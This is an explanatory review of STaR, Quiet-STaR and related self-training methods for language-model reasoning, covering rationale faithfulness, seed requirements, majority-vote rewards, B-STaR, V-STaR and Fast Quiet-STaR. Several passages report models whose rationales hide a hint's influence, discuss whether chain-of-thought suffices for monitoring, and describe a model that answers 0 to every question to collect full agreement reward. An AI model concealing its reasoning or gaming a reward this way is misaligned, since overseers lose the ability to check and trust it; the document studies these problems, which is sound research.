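Sufficiency measures whether the reasoning gives an outside reader enough to reach the answer. The researchers delete the answer wherever the reasoning states it and give the rest to a second model, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if the second model reaches the same answer both times. The test is lenient because reasoning can pass with steps missing, so a low score is stronger evidence than a high one.

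During training, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On a task about transforming matrices, the model's accuracy improved while its reasoning shrank to a general plan with no intermediate matrices.

Yu and colleagues then trained the model to answer directly, without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, direct answering scored about 5 points higher on average than reasoning. On the other tasks, reasoning scored 18 points higher. This supports the measures, because removing the reasoning did not lower the average score on tasks where they were low.

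Two repairs worked. The first was a little supervised training before RLVR, which the researchers tried on eight tasks with scores near zero. The training examples were reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini with the final answers left out. With 64 examples, causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency at about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. The second repair was to add either measure to the outcome reward, which generally raised both measures and left accuracy about the same as with RLVR alone. A model might have earned the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its reasoning, but the gains remained when the researchers removed such copies.

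These models didn't go through STaR's loop, but their training, like STaR's, rewarded only the final answer. About half the tasks showed no decline, so the results don't establish that such rewards always make rationales irrelevant to the answer. According to NYU Tandon's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Pavel Izmailov of New York University, who also works with Anthropic's reasoning-model team, rated the chances that current methods encourage faithful rationales as "not very high".

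### Can an unfaithful rationale still inform?

Zelikman and colleagues respond to their own concern by noting that STaR outperforms answer-only fine-tuning, which shows that rationales help on average. But STaR's lead on CommonsenseQA is 8.8 points without rationalization, so the rationale needs to make a difference on only about 9% of the questions. The model could have picked its answers to all the others without relying on the rationale. The researchers accept that the average improvement doesn't show that any particular rationale reflects how the model reached its answer.

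Zaman and Srivastava defend rationales on different grounds, arguing that a rationale can be incomplete without being unfaithful. No short text could list everything that affects a model's answer, so a rationale may omit a hint because it has to leave something out. When they sampled 16 rationales per question, the chance that at least one mentioned a hint attributed to a Stanford professor rose to nearly 90% for one model, but stayed below 50% for the other two. Taking more samples hardly raised the chance that a rationale would mention the black squares.

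Their stronger evidence comes from moving rationales between prompts. They took rationales that the model had written under a hint without mentioning it, and gave them back to the model with the hint removed. The hinted answer still became more probable, so part of the hint's influence came through the text. For the black squares, the hint generally influenced the answer more through the text than directly.

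This rules out the idea that such rationales have no effect on the answer, but the original worry remains. Suppose the professor's hint leads the model to argue for option B, and the argument then leads it to answer B. The argument is a real cause of the answer, but someone who reads it won't learn why the model argued for B. If the hidden influence were a prejudice, that would be what the reader most needed to know. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) supports this view, and found that 16 of the 42 medical AI papers it examined treated rationales as a way to interpret the model.

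A rationale probably reveals more when the model needs it to reach the answer, because the model can't easily leave out steps it has to work through in writing. METR, which evaluates AI systems, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that developers can treat a rationale as a scratchpad and ask whether it contains enough information to monitor the model. METR's experiments led it to conclude that the rationale might. Arav Dhoot tested 11 models from six families, replicating earlier work by Emmons and colleagues. The models followed simple hints unfaithfully at well above the baseline rate, but stayed near the baseline when using the hint required computation.

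If this holds for STaR, its arithmetic scratchpads should show more about how the model reached its answer than its commonsense rationales do. When a scratchpad was wrong, the final sum was nearly always wrong too, whereas GPT-J could learn to answer 60% of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly without a rationale.

### Quiet-STaR's thoughts

Quiet-STaR's thoughts are harder to assess because they aren't presented as explanations. Nothing in the training keeps them readable. Zelikman and colleagues expect them to be at least partly understandable, since the network that generates them learned to model ordinary language. But some of the most useful thoughts, like the one about the harder half of a proof, were nearly copies of the text that followed and included no reason for it.

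There is some evidence that the content of the thoughts matters. The thoughts compared at each position all have the same length, so a thought is rewarded for helping more than the others, not just for giving the model more time to compute. The researchers also cite earlier work by Goyal and colleagues, who gave a model a single "pause" token in place of a thought. Accuracy rose only from 26.9% to 28.8% on CommonsenseQA and fell on GSM8K. The comparison is rough because Goyal and colleagues used a different model and fine-tuned it on the tasks themselves.

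Still, the model doesn't have to use its thoughts, and without the mixing head it learned to ignore them. The mixing head's weight gives a partial check on whether a thought was used. A weight of zero means that the thought had no effect on that prediction. A high weight is less informative, because the prediction made after a thought also draws on the preceding text, and the model may be using only that text.

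Thoughts could also become more readable without becoming more useful. They looked more coherent when the researchers scored them on more of the following tokens, but using more than two tokens didn't improve benchmark results further. In several runs, benchmark accuracy eventually declined, which the researchers attributed to the thoughts changing their role during training.

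## Why does the method need a seed and checkable answers, and why does it stall?

STaR trains a model only on rationales it has already written, so a model that can't solve any problems has nothing to learn from. Zelikman and colleagues therefore require the starting model to score above chance with the few-shot seed in its prompt. GPT-2, which is older and much smaller than GPT-J, couldn't start learning this way even on addition.

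### How good the starting model must be

GPT-J also started badly on addition, getting fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right and almost none of the longer ones. Yet after one round of training with rationalization, it got 32% of the two-digit sums right. Each round used 10,000 sums of one to five digits, so the model probably solved fewer than 20 two-digit sums without a hint. Those few were useful because a correct total is good evidence that the working is correct. The shorter sums also helped. Without rationalization, the model generally had to master sums of one length before it made progress on the next.

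Blind guessing gets 20% on CommonsenseQA, so a score of 1% there would be useless. GPT-J's few-shot score with rationales was 36.6%, which is above chance but not far above what simple tricks achieve, so it may reflect only a little reasoning. The important measure is the margin over chance, as in the proof in *RL-STaR*.

The seed still matters after the first round. Without it in the prompt in later rounds, the rationales drift from the style of the original examples. Zelikman and colleagues see some advantages in this, because the model depends less on the quality and difficulty of the seed, and shorter prompts take less compute. But the model also gets gradually worse at rationalization. Keeping the seed in the prompt during fine-tuning raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 60.9% to 68.8% for STaR without rationalization, and from 69.9% to 72.5% with it. The lowest of these scores, 60.9%,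 is barely above the 60.0% of the model fine-tuned on answers alone.

### Which habits help

Goodman also co-authored *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025), which investigates why some models improve under outcome rewards and others hardly do. The researchers gave two models of three billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low scores, but Qwen ended at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

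Before training, Qwen checked its results and abandoned failing approaches much more often than Llama did. It also set subgoals and worked backwards from the target more often. To test whether these habits caused the difference, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on examples of them written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama then did as well as Qwen or better. Fine-tuning on placeholder text of the same length left Llama at 30–35%, so longer answers alone didn't help.

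Examples with the right habits and wrong answers, which STaR's filter would have discarded, worked as well as examples with correct answers. The answer key was still needed because the reinforcement learning that followed rewarded correct answers, and it can only amplify habits that appear in successful attempts. Llama got its new habits from a stronger model, so it wasn't entirely self-taught. The experiment covers only one game.

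### Without an answer key

Once the loop is running, the model's answers still have to be checked against something. Zelikman and colleagues suggested that the model's own most common answer could replace the answer key, and Huang, Gu and colleagues tried this the same year in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022). They had PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, write 32 rationales for each question, then trained it on every rationale that reached the most common answer.

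One question is how much a 10-dollar appetizer and four 20-dollar entrees cost with a 20% tip. Two of the three rationales shown reach 108 dollars, and the third leaves out the appetizer and reaches 96, so only the first two enter the training set. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 73.5% with one attempt per question, and from 74.4% to 82.1% with a majority vote at test time.

The method worked because PaLM's answers were more likely to be right when more of its attempts agreed. Wrong majorities also tended to be small, so they added fewer rationales to the training set. But those rationales stayed in, and a vote can't correct a mistake that most attempts share. GPT-J began at 3.1% on GSM8K, so its most common answer would presumably have been wrong most of the time. *Semantic Voting* (2025) points out that voting also requires answers that match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice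 options.

According to the Quiet-STaR paper, majority voting leads to lower final performance than known answers, but the loss can be small. In *Better, Faster* (2026), several Qwen2.5 models trained on majority answers gained 6.14% on average, slightly less than with the true answers.

Longer training brings a worse problem, because a model can also increase agreement by giving the same answer to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of training on science questions. The model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right result for a problem about a spinning wheel, then answered 0 again. All its attempts agreed, so it received the full reward despite the wrong answers.

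According to *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), such collapses become more severe as the training set grows. Every problem reinforces a general preference for one answer, while a change that affects only one problem gets reinforcement from that problem alone. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that every method it tested that drew rewards from the model's own confidence eventually failed, whatever the settings. These methods can bring out knowledge the model already has, but they also strengthen its confident errors.

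Quiet-STaR rewards a thought for helping the model predict the text that follows. That text comes from outside the model, so the model can't raise its reward just by being consistent with its own outputs. The text is readily available and covers every subject, but it isn't necessarily true. A thought that helps predict a false statement gets the same reward as one that helps equally with a true statement. Formal proof avoids this weakness because a program such as Lean checks every step, but someone first has to translate the problem into the program's language.

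### Problems that teach nothing

Even with a complete answer key, STaR gets no training signal from a problem the model fails. On CommonsenseQA, it could train on 69.7% of the problems, or 86.7% with rationalization. On GSM8K, it used only 25.0%, or 28.7% with rationalization. Rationalization itself supplied 0.5 percentage points of that increase, or about 37 of the 7,473 problems. The rest may have come from the ten extra rounds of training in that run.

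A hint is probably less useful in arithmetic because a final number reveals little about the steps that lead to it, whereas knowing the right option in a multiple-choice question at least gives the model something to argue for. The model could not solve most of the training problems, and its accuracy ended at 10.7%.

Sampling many attempts gives the model more chances at a hard problem, but later versions of the loop also stalled, typically after three to five rounds. In *B-STAR*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied why by training Mistral 7B for nine rounds on MATH, a collection of competition problems, with 32 attempts at each problem. They tracked exploration, the model's ability to produce varied correct solutions. When they rewarded only right answers, the variety of solutions fell sharply. The share of problems with several different correct solutions rose at first and then declined.

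The filter can cause this narrowing. Training a model on the solutions it finds most often makes it write them even more often, until its 32 attempts at a problem are nearly identical. The attempts then all fail if their shared approach doesn't work on that problem.

Zeng and colleagues also tracked how well the reward separated good solutions from bad ones. They write in their abstract that this declined too, but in their detailed results on MATH it kept improving, and they suspect that exploration is the main bottleneck. They count any solution with the right final answer as correct, so these measurements include lucky answers.

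Their remedy is to adjust two settings during training: the sampling temperature and the minimum score that a solution needs from a step scorer. They choose the settings that maximize the average of a balance score,

$$\min\left(\frac{n'}{n^*},\,1\right)\cdot\frac{n'}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of solutions kept for a problem, $n'$ is the number of different correct ones among them, and $n^*$ is the number wanted. Suppose six are wanted. Keeping just two solutions, both correct, scores 0.33, because there are too few. Keeping 64 with 16 correct scores 0.25, because most are wrong. Keeping eight with six correct scores 0.75.

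The chosen temperature started at 0.5 and rose to about 1.1 as the model improved. This may explain why higher temperatures hurt STaR, since much of the extra variety in a weak model's output is errors. Zeng and colleagues reached 27.8% on MATH and 53.8% on GSM8K, compared with 23.2% and 46.8% for similar training with fixed settings.

*V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses the failed solutions instead of discarding them. It trains a second model, the verifier, on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem. At test time, the main model writes many solutions and the verifier picks one. With LLaMA2 models, this raised accuracy by 6 to 17 points in mathematics and 4 to 12 points in programming over earlier self-training and verification methods. Some of the gain over self-training comes from having 64 attempts instead of one, but using the verifier to pick a solution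 also gave higher accuracy than a majority vote.

In V-STaR, the failed solutions mostly improved the choice between solutions, not the model's ability to write them. On a programming benchmark, a fourth round of training added only 0.3 points, and using the verifier to select the training solutions brought no substantial gain. V-STaR also starts from human-written solutions, which STaR was designed to do without.

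### Quiet-STaR's decline and cost

Quiet-STaR can train on almost unlimited text, but its accuracy doesn't keep improving with more training. When Huang, Xiong and colleagues repeated the training for *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025), they saw accuracy decline late in the run, as Zelikman and colleagues had. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at around step 100.

Training is unstable partly because the thoughts and the mixing head learn at the same time. If the mixing head gives a thought zero weight, the thought gets no training signal, even if it would have made the next token easy to predict. The method also takes a lot of compute, because the model writes a thought after every token although only a minority of tokens benefit.

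*Fast Quiet-STaR* reduces this computation in stages, shortening the thoughts from 16 tokens to 12 and then 8. In a final stage, the researchers train the model to predict text as well without thoughts as it did with them. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks.

| | Time to first token, Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B, % | Qwen2.5 7B, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.03 s | 32.0 | 48.7 |
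| Quiet-STaR, 16-token thoughts | 0.74 s | 39.2 | 57.5 |
| Fast Quiet-STaR, no thoughts | 0.03 s | 41.0 | 54.4 |

The final version runs as fast as the original model. It beat Quiet-STaR on Mistral, but on Qwen it kept only about two-thirds of Quiet-STaR's gain. Training still requires thoughts, but the finished model no longer writes any, so a person has none to read or check. Zelikman and colleagues tried only a seven-billion-parameter model and expected a better one to benefit more. Qwen started higher and gained slightly more than Mistral, but it is no larger, so the effect of size remains unknown.

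### Is the plateau a general ceiling?

Some researchers think that outcome rewards mostly make a model more reliable at what it can already do. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) cites Yue and colleagues (2025), among others, for this view, but adds that broader exploration may change the result.

Experiments by Zeng and colleagues give some support to both sides. A model trained on its own correct answers was more reliable than one fine-tuned on human solutions, but it covered fewer problems. It solved 23.0% of MATH with one attempt per problem, compared with 17.0% for the model trained on human solutions. With 32 attempts, it solved 57.2% at least once, compared with 60.8% for the other model. B-STaR's adjustments and step scorer raised the self-trained model's results to 27.8% with one attempt and 67.2% with 32, so self-training doesn't have to narrow what a model can solve.

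How a trained model compares with its base model also depends on whether lucky answers count. When Wen and colleagues excluded them, their RLVR-trained model kept its lead even with many attempts.

On long problems, it is also harder to distinguish sharpening an old ability from adding a new one. Suppose a model gets each step right 30% of the time, and the steps are independent. It will solve a 20-step problem about three or four times in 100 billion attempts, too rarely for any realistic amount of sampling to show that it can. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 98%, the model will solve the long problem about two times in three. For practical purposes the solution is new, even though the model was already capable of each step.

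STaR's results on addition are consistent with this. At first, GPT-J got almost no sums of three or more digits right, but by the end most of its answers were correct. In a further experiment with longer training sums, it also solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, lengths it had never trained on.

By late 2026, the strongest models can do research-level mathematics, and they get much of their skill from outcome rewards. STaR's 10.7% on grade-school problems therefore reflects a weak starting model and a single attempt per problem more than a limit of outcome rewards. The later progress doesn't settle the dispute over whether outcome rewards create new abilities, because the newer models also have much better pretraining. A fair test would compare each model with its own base model on long problems and count only sound solutions.
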